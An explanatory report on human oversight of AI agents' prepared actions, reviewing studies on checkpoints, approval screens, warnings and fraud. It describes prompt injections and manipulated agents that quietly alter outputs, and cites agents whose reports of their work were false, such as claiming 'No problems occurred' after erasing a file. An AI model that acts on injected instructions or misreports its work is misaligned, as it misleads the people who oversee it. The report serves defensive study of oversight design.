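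The firm may have the same weak incentive towards its customers or suppliers. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that companies' spending on verification falls towards the minimum when they face almost no liability for failures they didn't check for. Employers can strengthen their workers' incentive by rewarding checks. In the model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), this leads more workers to check AI output and shrinks the range of cases in which AI lowers quality. But employers would have to observe the checking itself, because workers rewarded for clicks could click more without checking more.

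There is some evidence that people weigh costs and benefits like this. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues had 114 people solve difficult mazes with suggestions from a simulated AI. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

People don't judge very accurately whether a check is worth the time. Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018), in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, gave people a simulated bank account holding up to $5 of real money. They told participants the risk of being hacked and how much an extra login step would reduce it. Only 48% made the choice with the better expected value in the first round, and 58% in the second. In the first round, 63% chose correctly when the risk was highest and the extra step was always worth taking,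 compared with 33% when the risk was lowest and the step was never worth taking.

Owners who approve an agent's payments usually don't know p, so they may do worse. Participants' first-round choice was the strongest predictor of their second-round choice, so owners may also stick with whatever they did first.

Redmiles and colleagues also estimated the costs and savings of the extra login step for every 1,000 workers on an online platform. If everyone used it, it would cost $275 of their time and prevent $148 of losses. If only those who stood to gain used it, it would cost $32 and prevent $128. Some of the inputs were arbitrary, but the example shows how a targeted precaution can keep most of the benefit at a much lower cost. The owner could similarly phone suppliers only when an account number is new.

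### When should an agent pause?

In a long task, an early check can save the agent from building on a mistake. *When Should Users Check?* offers a model for choosing where to put such checks. The researchers first watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks. Most checked whether the result looked right. If it didn't, they went back through the steps to find the first wrong one, then corrected the agent, which redid the work from that point.

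*When Should Users Check?* turns this cycle into a calculation of expected time. Its main inputs are the chance that the agent gets each step right and the time needed to confirm a result, inspect a step during diagnosis and redo a step. For each possible next checkpoint, the expected time is the sum of:

- the time to confirm the result there;
- the chance that every step since the last check was right, multiplied by the expected time for the rest of the task;
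- for each step that could be the first wrong one, the chance of that error multiplied by the time to diagnose it, correct it, redo the affected steps and finish the task.

The program starts from the end of the task and works backwards, choosing the checkpoint that gives the lowest total time. The time a person spends correcting an error doesn't affect the choice, because they have to correct it no matter when they find it.

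In one five-step example, the agent's chances of getting each step right are 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, and confirming, inspecting and redoing each take one unit of time. Once the user has verified step 1, it is best to check again after steps 2, 3 and 5. Checking after step 4 as well would take more time than it saved.

The researchers then tested the model with 48 people and a simulated agent that made planted mistakes while shopping, editing images or playing Overcooked. Compared with checking only at the end, the checkpoints reduced the average completion time by 13.54%, from 264.7 seconds to 228.9. Thirty-nine participants preferred the checkpoints.

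Most of the saving came from early mistakes, for which the checkpoints cut the time by about 29%. They cut it by about 2% when the mistake came in the middle, and increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late.

The average saving would probably be smaller in real use. The main comparison appears to include only tasks with a planted mistake. At the accuracy assumed in the model, about a third of tasks would have no mistake, and extra checks on those tasks only add time.

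The model also assumes that a check always reveals an error, but people in the researchers' preliminary study sometimes missed errors. It accounts only for time, not for the size of the loss. An agent can redo a wrong step in a shopping basket, but it can't unsend an email. The researchers suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

For a simulated 16-step task, the model places a check after nearly every step if the agent gets 70% or fewer of its steps right. At 99%, it places only one check, at the end. A more reliable agent needs fewer interruptions, but the user can then catch mistakes only at that final check.

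### What does a second reviewer add?

Anthropic also gave the dangerous commands from its study of 1,053 testers to a machine reviewer, a separate AI model that allows or blocks actions. Because the testers and the reviewer judged the same commands, the results show how much each would add to the other.

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
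| Machine allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either reviewer could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That is 800 more than the person caught alone and six more than the machine caught alone (89.0%).

Assuming that people and the machine make mistakes independently leads to an overestimate of their combined catch rate. People caught 13.6% of all the commands, but only six, or about 5%, of the 116 that the machine missed. If the mistakes had been independent, people would have caught about 16 of those 116, for a combined total of 953. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large shortfall. Some commands probably looked less dangerous to both people and the machine.

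The testers may have noticed fewer than six of the 116. If they refused 3% of prompts regardless of content, they would have stopped three or four by chance.

On these figures, a second check is much harder to justify when the possible loss is small. With $500 at stake, a five-second glance by a person with no machine reviewer breaks even if 0.12% of the agent's actions are bad. If the person looks after the machine reviewer, the glance breaks even only if about 2.9% of the agent's original actions were bad, because the person catches just six more of every 1,053 bad actions. With $50,000 at stake, that threshold falls to about 0.03%, so a second look could still be worthwhile. The calculation leaves out false rejections, which also add up when either reviewer can stop an action.

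However, the testers weren't checking actions that a machine had already approved. People who know about that approval might look even less carefully, but they might do better if they had information the machine lacked. Someone who rereads the same payment screen will probably miss the forged account number too, but a phone call to the supplier could expose it.

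## How can a prepared action deceive its reviewer?

An attacker can make a bad action harder to catch by controlling what the reviewer sees. The attacker can feed the agent false information so that it prepares a harmful action that looks normal, or tamper with the approval screen so that it shows one action while the system carries out another.

### Fraud that arrives as finished work

An ordinary phishing message comes from a stranger and is unrequested, which is already a reason to be suspicious. But someone who gives an agent a job expects the result and wants to finish. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are You Sure?* that the user's main question therefore changes from "Is this safe?" to "Is this done?"

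The agent can also remove warning signs. If a thief emails a forged invoice to a firm's owner, the owner may notice an odd sender address or an unusually urgent tone. If the agent reads the email and prepares the transfer instead, the owner sees only a tidy card with the supplier's name.

Li and colleagues tested how often people notice this kind of deception. They recruited 303 people, 39% of whom worked in IT or other technical jobs, and each did three of nine tasks with an agent that the researchers had manipulated. One agent added $10 to a rival's fare when comparing rides. Another copied information about the user's recent heart surgery from a medical appointment into a flight booking, and another overstated a patient's score on a depression questionnaire. The researchers presented the tasks as ordinary work and later asked whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual or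 questionable.

The paper's two headline figures, 8.6% and 2.7%, come from participants whose only warning was a general notice at the start. The 8.6% includes everyone who answered "yes" or "unsure" when asked about anything unusual. The 2.7% includes only those who could also describe the attack correctly. A reviewer can refuse a suspicious payment without understanding how the fraud works, so the 8.6% is more relevant to the decision to approve.

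The paper describes both figures as shares of participants, but they appear to be shares of tasks. They match 47 and 15 out of 549 tasks. Across the whole study, 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed an attack, which is higher than the rate the paper gives for any group.

Both figures measure what people noticed, not what they stopped. A user might find a fare odd and book the ride anyway. In one task, the agent sent out private information on its own and deleted the evidence, so the user had nothing to refuse. The study also didn't test ordinary phishing for comparison, so it can't show that an agent deceives people more easily than a stranger's email does.

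### Which warnings helped?

Li and colleagues gave each participant one of three warnings. The table shows how often people noticed something unusual.

| Warning | All participants | Technical professionals | Other users |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Icon and reminder beside every response | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Alert that interrupts the user | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

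Only 24% of users noticed the message at the start. The alert did better because it appeared when the agent's output was suspicious, and the user had to acknowledge it before continuing. Even with the alert, people reported nothing unusual in three quarters of tasks.

Some of the improvement may come from the question itself, because someone who has just seen a security alert has a reason to answer "yes" or "unsure" when asked about anything unusual. But correct descriptions of the attack also seem to have risen, from 2.7% with the notice to 17.2% with the alert, so at least some people understood more.

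The alert helped most when the fault was easy to check. When the manipulated agent put an odd spelling into a cover letter, 6.3% of people caught it with the notice and 40% with the alert. For the inflated fare, the shares were 7.9% and 15%. A user can find a strange spelling by reading the letter, but has to look up the rival's price somewhere else to discover the extra $10. Only about 20 people did each task with the alert, so 15% is about three people.

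The researchers planted every attack, so they could easily show the alert at the right moment. A real product would need to detect the attack first, and it would sometimes interrupt people over harmless output. If its detector were very reliable, blocking the action would probably work better than asking the user about it.

Warnings can also reassure people who miss the attack. Many people who saw reminders or alerts but didn't notice the attack said they trusted AI more after the study. One said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". Among people shown the alert, those who missed the attack rated the experience as more pleasant (4.59 out of 5) than those who noticed it (3.96).

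### Did expertise protect people?

Li and colleagues conclude that technical experts can be easier to deceive, because they judge the quality of an agent's output and take its process for granted. Professionals noticed slightly less than other users in all three groups, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. In the group shown only the notice, professionals noticed something in about 14 of 207 tasks and other users in 33 of 342. No professional noticed anything in one coding task, but few other users did either (8.1%).

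The result for education is stronger. People with a master's degree or doctorate noticed something in 4.6% of tasks, compared with 10.7% for people with less education. People who had said they were good at spotting problems with AI were not detectably more likely to notice something than the rest.

Expertise helped Dissanayake's programmers and Dratsch's radiologists, but they were looking for the kinds of errors they knew from their work. A programmer has no similar advantage in guessing that someone has tampered with what the agent read. Li's results give no sign that expertise helps people notice such attacks, though they don't establish that it makes people worse at it.

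The paper also argues that people recognise risky tasks but don't act on what they know. Participants rated the attack on the medical task as the most severe, at 4.33 out of 5, yet noticed it only 7.3% of the time. But in the paper's sample questionnaire, participants read an explanation of the manipulation before rating its severity. The ratings therefore measure how severe people thought the attack was once they knew about it, and can't show whether they sensed the risk while working.

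### Overseeing an agent on manipulative pages

A website can mislead an agent without hacking it or hiding instructions, by using *dark patterns*. These are interface designs that push people towards choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box that shares their data. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 16 dark patterns on mock shopping, social media and video sites.

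Twenty-two people did eight tasks themselves and oversaw eight done by Operator, a browser agent from OpenAI. They oversaw the agent by watching a recording of its work, which they could pause. They could let the recording continue if they approved, or skip the task if they objected.

People avoided ten of the dark patterns more often when overseeing the agent than when working alone. Overseeing the agent made no difference for four patterns, and people avoided two less often.

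Much of the avoidance seems to be due to the agent. When the researchers tested Operator without anyone overseeing it, it avoided 11 of the 16 dark patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. With a person overseeing, the avoidance rate was above 90% for each of the 11, but much lower for the five where the agent had asked for a decision.

| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing |
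|---|---|---|
| Box ticked in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Disguised information | 20.0% | 33.3% |

People still did better on four of these five when overseeing than when working alone, so a pause for approval may have helped them. Each percentage comes from only about 11 people, though.

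Participants often avoided a dark pattern by ending the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. They didn't need to recognise the manipulation to do this. Stopping may be a sensible precaution, but every site in the study contained a dark pattern, so the study did not measure how often participants would have abandoned a harmless task.

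Oversight also narrowed people's attention. Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of responses when overseeing the agent and 59% when working alone. Several looked only at the product the agent picked, and one said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Eight people described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and 13 said they had to guess why it made its choices. Tang and colleagues describe this as a heavy mental load, based on participants' accounts.

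A prefilled action would spare the user some of this effort, because the approval card stays still while they read it. But it would probably narrow the user's attention even more. A card for a staged purchase usually shows the chosen product and its price, without the page where the agent found it or the alternatives it rejected.

### The false screen at Bybit

Around February 21, 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, according to the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). No AI agent prepared the transaction, but the approval step was much like the final click that approves an agent's prepared action. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that Bybit's wallet required at least three people to approve a transfer.

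The attackers had broken into the systems of Safe{Wallet}, the outside service that Bybit used to approve transfers. Bybit (2025) said this let them "totally deceive signers into approving a malicious transaction". The signers' screens showed what looked like a legitimate transfer to the intended destination, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said every signer had seen the correct address (Blockworks, *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe's transaction security*).

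Requiring several signatures protects a company against one careless or dishonest employee, but it did little here because the signers all relied on the same false display. A firm would have the same problem if three people checked an agent's payment on the same compromised screen.

The signers could also have checked the transaction on a hardware wallet, a separate device used for signing. Blockworks' *Profiting from disaster* reports that Zhou, who signed last, admitted not fully verifying it there. A fuller check might have exposed the substitution, but only if the device showed the transaction in a form a person could understand.

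Bybit and the wallet's team both say that the signers approved a disguised transaction. Both companies had reputations to protect. Bybit stressed that nobody had compromised its own infrastructure, and the wallet's team, in a statement published by the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025), that outside researchers had found no vulnerability in its source code.

MSMT, a group of eleven governments that monitors sanctions on North Korea, describes two related thefts in 2024. At the Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin, attackers manipulated transaction requests and took about $308 million. The Indian exchange WazirX lost about $230 million although its wallet required four signatures, three from the exchange and one from an outside custody company. An investigation found no evidence that anyone had compromised the three devices WazirX used to approve the transaction. Security researchers speculate that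 attackers altered the underlying request before the three employees signed it.

An agent's approval card is software, so a fault or an attack could make the system run something other than what the user approved.

### Binding the approval to the payee and amount

The remedy is binding, which requires a display that an attacker can't alter and an approval that is valid only for the values on that display. Bybit's signers had no such display. Their signatures authorised exactly the transaction they signed, but the display had shown them a different one.

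EU law has required a form of binding for most online payments since September 2019. The rule on *dynamic linking* in Delegated Regulation 2018/389 requires a bank or other payment provider to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. Approving the payment produces an authentication code specific to both, and the code becomes invalid if either changes. The provider must also protect the information on the payer's screen against tampering.

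The regulation doesn't prescribe one technical method, but a simple version could work as follows. The owner uses their phone to approve a €500 payment to a supplier. The phone calculates a code from the supplier's account number, the amount and a secret key it shares with the bank. When the payment request arrives, the bank repeats the calculation. If someone has changed a single digit of the account number, the codes don't match and the bank refuses the payment.

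The rule has gaps. When a customer approves a batch of payments, the code has to be specific to the total and the payees but not to each amount, so swapping the amounts due to two suppliers could leave the code valid. Providers may also skip the procedure for some payments, including small ones and those to payees on the customer's list of trusted beneficiaries.

Evidence that the rule reduces fraud is indirect. A 2024 report by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank found that fraud rates for card payments were about ten times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where the EU's authentication rules may not apply. But those rules also require two independent proofs of identity, and payments outside the area may be riskier for other reasons, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from dynamic linking.

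Agent developers could use the same method for other actions. Approval of an email would cover its recipients, text and exact attachment contents, and any later change would require a new approval. The program that carries out the action should build the card from the values it is about to use. If the agent summarizes its own work on the card, the card is only as trustworthy as the agent. Large payments would be safer if the card appeared on a device that the agent can't control. Number matching, in which a user copies a number from one screen to another, does not by itself tie the approval to a payee or an amount.

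Dynamic linking would not protect the owner from the forged invoice, because the bank would display the thief's account number, the owner would approve it, and the bank would pay that account.

A newer EU rule, *verification of payee*, gives the owner a better chance of catching the fraud. Since October 9, 2025, payment providers in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the account number and report a mismatch before the customer authorises a transfer. If the agent has entered the supplier's name with the thief's account number, the bank should warn the owner, using information that isn't on the invoice or the agent's card.

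The owner can still ignore the warning and pay. Business customers can also opt out of the check when they submit payments in bulk, and a firm might well have an agent pay its suppliers that way. And the check confirms only who holds the account, not whether the firm owes that person any money.

### When the screen is accurate and the action is harmful

In *consent phishing*, an attacker gets people to approve a hostile app on a genuine permission screen. The victim follows a link to a page where a company such as Microsoft or Google lists the permissions the app would receive. Approving them lets the attacker into the account through the app. The Cloud Security Alliance points out that multifactor authentication is then useless, because the victim has already granted access.

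Binding can't fix this, because the screen lists the correct permissions and the service grants exactly those. Microsoft gives the example of an honest event-planning app that asks to see a user's contacts and send mail on the user's behalf, so that the user can share plans with friends. A hostile app could request the same permissions, and the user couldn't tell from the list what its maker intended to do with them.

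In its early advice on these attacks, Microsoft (2020) told organisations to teach people to look for poor spelling and to make sure they recognised the app's name and web address. Good spelling is now weak evidence that an app is genuine, because anyone can have a language model correct their text. In separate guidance, Microsoft warns that names and addresses don't prove an app is authentic either, because attackers imitate them. It recommends using apps from verified publishers and allowing access only to trusted apps that meet certain criteria. Such a rule can stop a hostile app even if the employee would have clicked "Accept".

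The same limit applies to an agent's prefilled actions, some of which do harm that is visible only across several steps. In Li's flight-booking task, a perfectly bound approval would ensure that the airline received the note about heart surgery exactly as it appeared on the form. A user who read the form could see the note and delete it. But in the ride comparison, the booking could show the right company and price even though the user chose it because of a false fare for the rival. The user could discover this only by knowing the rival's real price, which is not part of the booking.

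## Does showing reviewers better evidence help?

Reviewers can't catch a fault if nothing on the approval screen points to it. Developers could show them more, such as the agent's earlier steps, the documents it used or an explanation of its choices. But this takes time to read, and people can trust an explanation as uncritically as the action it explains. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain and colleagues tested how much an approval screen should contain.

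### An allowed file for an allowed recipient

In the main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor "summary totals only". A prompt injection in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for approval to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files to this auditor, and the file name looks ordinary. The request breaks the user's instruction only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

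Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation because a reviewer can recognise it only by connecting the request to earlier events. A local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the request itself.

They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media to review an agent's requests involving email and calendars, cloud documents and purchasing. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, for a total of 960, using one of four screens:

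- a bare prompt with a short description of the action;
- an exact-action screen, which added details such as the actual file and recipient;
- a log screen, which added the user's original instruction and a list of the agent's steps in time order;
- a consequence screen, which had the same facts as the log screen but organised them around a statement of what the action would do.

| Screen | Malicious requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
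|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Adding information, without reorganising it, produced nearly three quarters of the improvement. Participants also became better at telling malicious requests from harmless ones. With the consequence screen, they refused 37 more malicious requests than with the bare prompt, but only seven more harmless ones, out of 120 of each kind.

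The benefit of the last step is uncertain. After adjusting for differences such as the type of task, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the consequence screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The evidence that the screen saved time is a little stronger. Participants decided about five seconds faster with it than with the log, and the interval for that difference just excludes zero.

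The log screen added both the user's instruction and the agent's history, so the experiment can't show which helped more. A reminder of the instruction, "summary totals only", takes a second to read, far less than a 12-step log. If the reminder accounted for most of the improvement, developers could get much of the benefit while giving reviewers very little extra to read.

### How the consequence screen works

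Four design principles lie behind the consequence screen:

- Show the user's original restriction word for word, so that the reviewer doesn't have to rely on memory.
- Show the exact action that will run, and bind the approval to it.
- State the combined effect of the action and the steps that led to it.
- Link every claim to the events that support it, and show missing evidence as missing.

In the invoice example, the restriction appears at the top of the screen, with the file's history and the pending email below it. The statement "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" appears just above the buttons, followed by a sentence explaining that approval would send the attachment to the auditor. The screen doesn't label this a violation, so the reviewer has to compare the statement with the restriction. The reviewer can also open the two events behind the statement.

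Monitoring software outside the agent supplies these facts. It records the agent's tool calls and ignores the agent's description of them. When the agent creates a file, the software links it to everything the agent used to make it, so report.csv stays linked to the raw rows. A genuine summary would also be linked to those rows, since the agent would calculate the totals from them. The software therefore also has to check how the agent produced the file.

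The experiment assumed that the software got this right. In a separate test without reviewers, the software detected 107 of 120 violations (89.2%), missed seven, and reported that the evidence was incomplete for the other six. When part of the record was missing, it detected 51 of 80 cumulative violations, down from 69. In real use, a reviewer would sometimes see a statement that left out the problem.

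The consequence screen did not clearly help more with the violations it was designed for than with others. Participants approved 29 of 80 cumulative violations with the log and 22 of 80 with the consequence screen, a drop of about nine percentage points. Approvals of local violations fell from 10 to 7 out of 40, or about eight points. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 with either screen. These groups are small and overlap. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one statement may be too compressed to convey a multi-step chain, and that a diagram or a step-by-step derivation might work better.

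### Half the requests were malicious

Six of each participant's 12 requests were malicious, whereas nearly all of an ordinary agent's requests are harmless. Seeing so many malicious requests may have made participants unusually suspicious. Even with the bare prompt, they refused 8% of the harmless requests. People miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, so in everyday use they would probably catch a smaller share of malicious requests with the same screens.

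False rejections would also become a bigger problem. Suppose an agent prepares 1,000 actions, of which ten are bad. At the rates in the experiment, reviewers using the consequence screen would stop seven or eight of the bad ones and refuse about 140 good ones. Few reviewers would put up with that for long. Reviewers would probably start approving more readily, which would let more bad actions through.

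The extra reading could still be worthwhile. Compared with the bare prompt, the consequence screen took 17 seconds longer and raised the catch rate by 31 percentage points. If an owner's time is worth $60 an hour and a bad payment would lose them $500, the extra time is worthwhile when at least 0.18% of payments are bad. If each extra false rejection adds five minutes of work, the threshold rises to about 0.37%. Both figures assume that the catch rates hold when bad payments are that rare, so the true thresholds are probably higher.

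### What people miss in an agent's log

The log in that experiment was accurate because separate software recorded it. Many products show the agent's own account of its work instead. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report three studies of how people check such an account, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, browses the web and shows its plan, a description of each action and a series of screenshots.

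In the first study, participants found this display long and repetitive, and missed small errors that mattered. One person, who was supposed to order only a pizza, added garlic puffs and fries. The log showed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but there were only two. Another task was to find out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. In six attempts, the agent estimated the youth price because it couldn't find it. Only three of the six participants noticed. One participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

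Agents' accounts of their own actions can be badly wrong. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have done so. In one case, an agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. Approval prompts often don't help either, because they show a command but not its effects. For example, a routine command to build a program can run a script hidden in somebody else's code, and that script can read the user's login key.

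Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes and lists the files the agent has added, edited, deleted or renamed, so that the user can review the changes before they become permanent. In their tests, agents used this record to notice and undo harmful changes in 8 of 11 tasks. The researchers didn't test how many harmful changes people would catch.

Some indirect evidence suggests that people check more carefully when they can see the changes themselves. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in a file, less often approved four types of action, including destructive commands, without close review. They may simply be more careful people. But being careful with code wasn't enough by itself. Of the developers who carefully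 reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers.

### Faster checking and more confidence

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tried three shorter displays. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the ranking is tentative. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. But an agent can follow a sensible process and still copy the wrong number, and a summary of its steps would not show the error.

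In the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full log and screenshots and compared this design with the original display, using four tasks for each. Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new design and 271 with the original. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new design and 73% with the original, a difference of two judgements out of 48. With so few participants, both differences could be due to chance.

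The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The two extra correct judgements with the new display came from correct answers that people no longer rejected. So the new display didn't make reviewers better at stopping errors, which is the main purpose of the final approval.

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new design than with the old one, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. The green check marks beside completed requirements may have contributed. One participant said the display seemed "100% confident". The researchers prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's log, and they checked off even requirements that were wrongly logged as met.

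### When does an explanation help?

An explanation is most useful when checking it takes much less effort than doing the task. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with mazes of different sizes. A simulated AI suggested one of four exits, and some participants also saw a highlighted path to that exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. The researchers also found that people check more when they earn more for a correct answer.

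In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path didn't measurably reduce the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. In the small ones, people could easily find the exit themselves. In the largest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side, the path did reduce that share, because following a line is much easier than searching for a way out.

The form of the explanation mattered too. When the AI listed the same path as directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted about as many wrong suggestions as they did without an explanation. Another 15 participants saw the path turn blue after it crossed a wall, and none accepted a wrong suggestion. The group was tiny, but the result suggests that people will reject a wrong answer if the display makes the error obvious.

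Mazes are unusually easy to check, because anyone can see that a path through a wall is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that explanations help only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification. An agent may truthfully tell the firm's owner that it took the account number from the invoice, but that doesn't help the owner find out whether the invoice is forged.

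### One more thing to trust

An explanation can also make people worse at catching errors. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check fields, such as a study's location, that an AI had filled in from wildlife conservation articles. About 30% of the entries were wrong. Participants could consult the full article, three relevant passages from it, or an explanation written by a language model.

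People checked entries faster with passages or explanations than with the full article. They judged the entries about as accurately with passages as with the full article, but missed more of the wrong ones with explanations. There were signs that this problem was worse for complex answers.

The researchers told the model to justify every entry, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes explained why an entry was incorrect. A more neutral explanation might do less harm, but an agent that gives reasons for its own action is also justifying it. The SemaClaw design includes the agent's rationale in its approval requests but not the invoice, and these results suggest that the invoice would be more useful.

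Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found a similar pattern when people checked facts with an AI assistant. People relied on the assistant too much when they saw its explanation, verdict and confidence. Showing them only search results and quotations helped when the assistant was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. In a system that sent people only the sentences the AI was least sure about, this evidence raised overall accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. But the evidence stopped helping as people gained practice, so a short experiment may overstate the lasting benefit for someone who approves an agent's work every day.

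Showing reviewers alternatives may not help them catch errors either. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model's own answer was right but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

A consequence statement carries the same risk. Hossain and colleagues call it "a new point of trust" and warn that a confident but incorrect statement could produce the automation bias it is meant to prevent. They propose showing reviewers deliberately wrong statements and counting how many they catch. Until somebody does, the 24.2% unsafe approval rate in their experiment applies only to a monitor that never makes mistakes.

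### What should an email, a form and a payment show?

An approval card for an email should show the actual recipients, the full text, the attachment and the user's original instruction. Hossain and colleagues tested showing exact details and the original instruction in simulated tasks that included email, but they didn't report the email results separately. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, nearly everyone was dissatisfied when the agent sent an email without showing it to them first. This doesn't tell us whether seeing the email helps people catch errors. A sentence explaining where the attachment's contents came from has also been tested, but it's uncertain whether it helps more than a log. Highlighting a recipient the user has never written to might also help, but this is an inference from the blue path in the maze.

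Each entry on a form should have the relevant source passage beside it, with a link to the whole document. Irons and colleagues tested passages and full documents, but not links between them, and their participants were checking extracted data rather than a form they were about to submit. The form should also mark entries the agent guessed, though this recommendation is an inference. Grunde-McLaughlin's participants liked seeing the agent's assumptions, but the final design that listed them didn't help people catch more wrong answers. Showing a passage beside each entry also can't reveal a missing entry. An expense form could list card payments that match nothing on the claim, which would reveal the forgotten taxi, but this is also untested.

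For a payment, the card should show the payee, account number and amount that the system will use. The purchasing tasks in Hossain's experiment offer some support for showing exact details, but nobody has tested this card. Showing the relevant part of the invoice would help the owner catch a copying error, but it would also make a forged invoice more convincing, because the thief's account number on the invoice would match the one on the card.

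To expose the forgery, the card needs evidence from another source, such as the account number the firm last used for this supplier, with any difference highlighted. This is an inference from the maze experiments, where people did best when the error was impossible to overlook. If the firm has never paid the supplier, the card should show that there is no earlier account number to compare, and leave out the green check mark.

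## Does making approval slower or harder help?

Highlighting a changed account number helps only if the user looks at the card before clicking. Developers can make approval slower or harder, in the hope that users will put the extra effort into checking. They can make the user wait, notice a change in the dialog, type something, work out an answer before seeing the agent's, or find a planted fault. Users can wait ten seconds without reading anything, but to copy out an account number they at least have to look at it.

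### Waiting and noticing

*Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested several of these designs on people who thought they were reviewing online games. One game's website, which the researchers controlled, asked them to install a fake plug-in. The installation dialog named the publisher as "Microsoft" for some people and "Miicr0s0ft" for others.

In a separate experiment, people repeatedly dismissed the same dialog for two and a half minutes. One line in it counted the dialogs so far. The researchers then replaced that line with an instruction to press "No" to finish early, and recorded who did so the first time the instruction appeared.

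| Dialog | Installed from "Miicr0s0ft" | Installed from Microsoft | Followed the new instruction at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 61% | 63% | 14% |
| Key line in yellow on black | 39% | 65% | 15% |
| Moving highlight and a five-second delay | 31% | 60% | 59% |
| Swipe the mouse across the key line | 36% | 56% | 58% |
| Retype the key line | 32% | 60% | 73% |

The fake publisher's name made almost no difference with the plain dialog. Yellow on black helped people seeing the dialog for the first time, but after many repetitions it worked no better than plain text. Colour doesn't require the user to do anything, so it is easy to ignore once it becomes familiar.

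The delay worked much better, although the moving highlight may explain some of the improvement. A longer delay didn't add much. In another experiment, a game asked for access to all of the user's files. Increasing the delay from five seconds to ten reduced approvals from 27% to 19%, but it also reduced approvals of a harmless request from 36% to 24%. These figures are rough because each group had only about 35 people, but the longer wait seems to have made people give up rather than judge better.

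A timer can run out without anyone having used the time to think. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) notes that designs like this usually end at a fixed point, such as a set time or a required action. People can also do something else while they wait. In *Drag or Traction* (2026), a small study of designers using AI, one way designers coped with delays was to leave the AI running in the background and do other work. Research summarised in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) found that predictable waits let people prepare their next action. An owner who knows that the approval button unlocks after five seconds may have the pointer ready to click it.

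### Dialogs that change their appearance

Another approach is to keep changing the dialog's design so that it stays unfamiliar. Anderson and colleagues built a warning that changed its appearance each time it was shown. Brain scans and mouse tracking both showed that people got used to it more slowly than to a conventional warning. Vance and colleagues later found that this advantage lasted throughout a five-day experiment and held up in a three-week study of students installing apps. A university summary, BYU Marriott's *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), reports that slight changes in appearance led people to heed warnings 20 percent more of the time.

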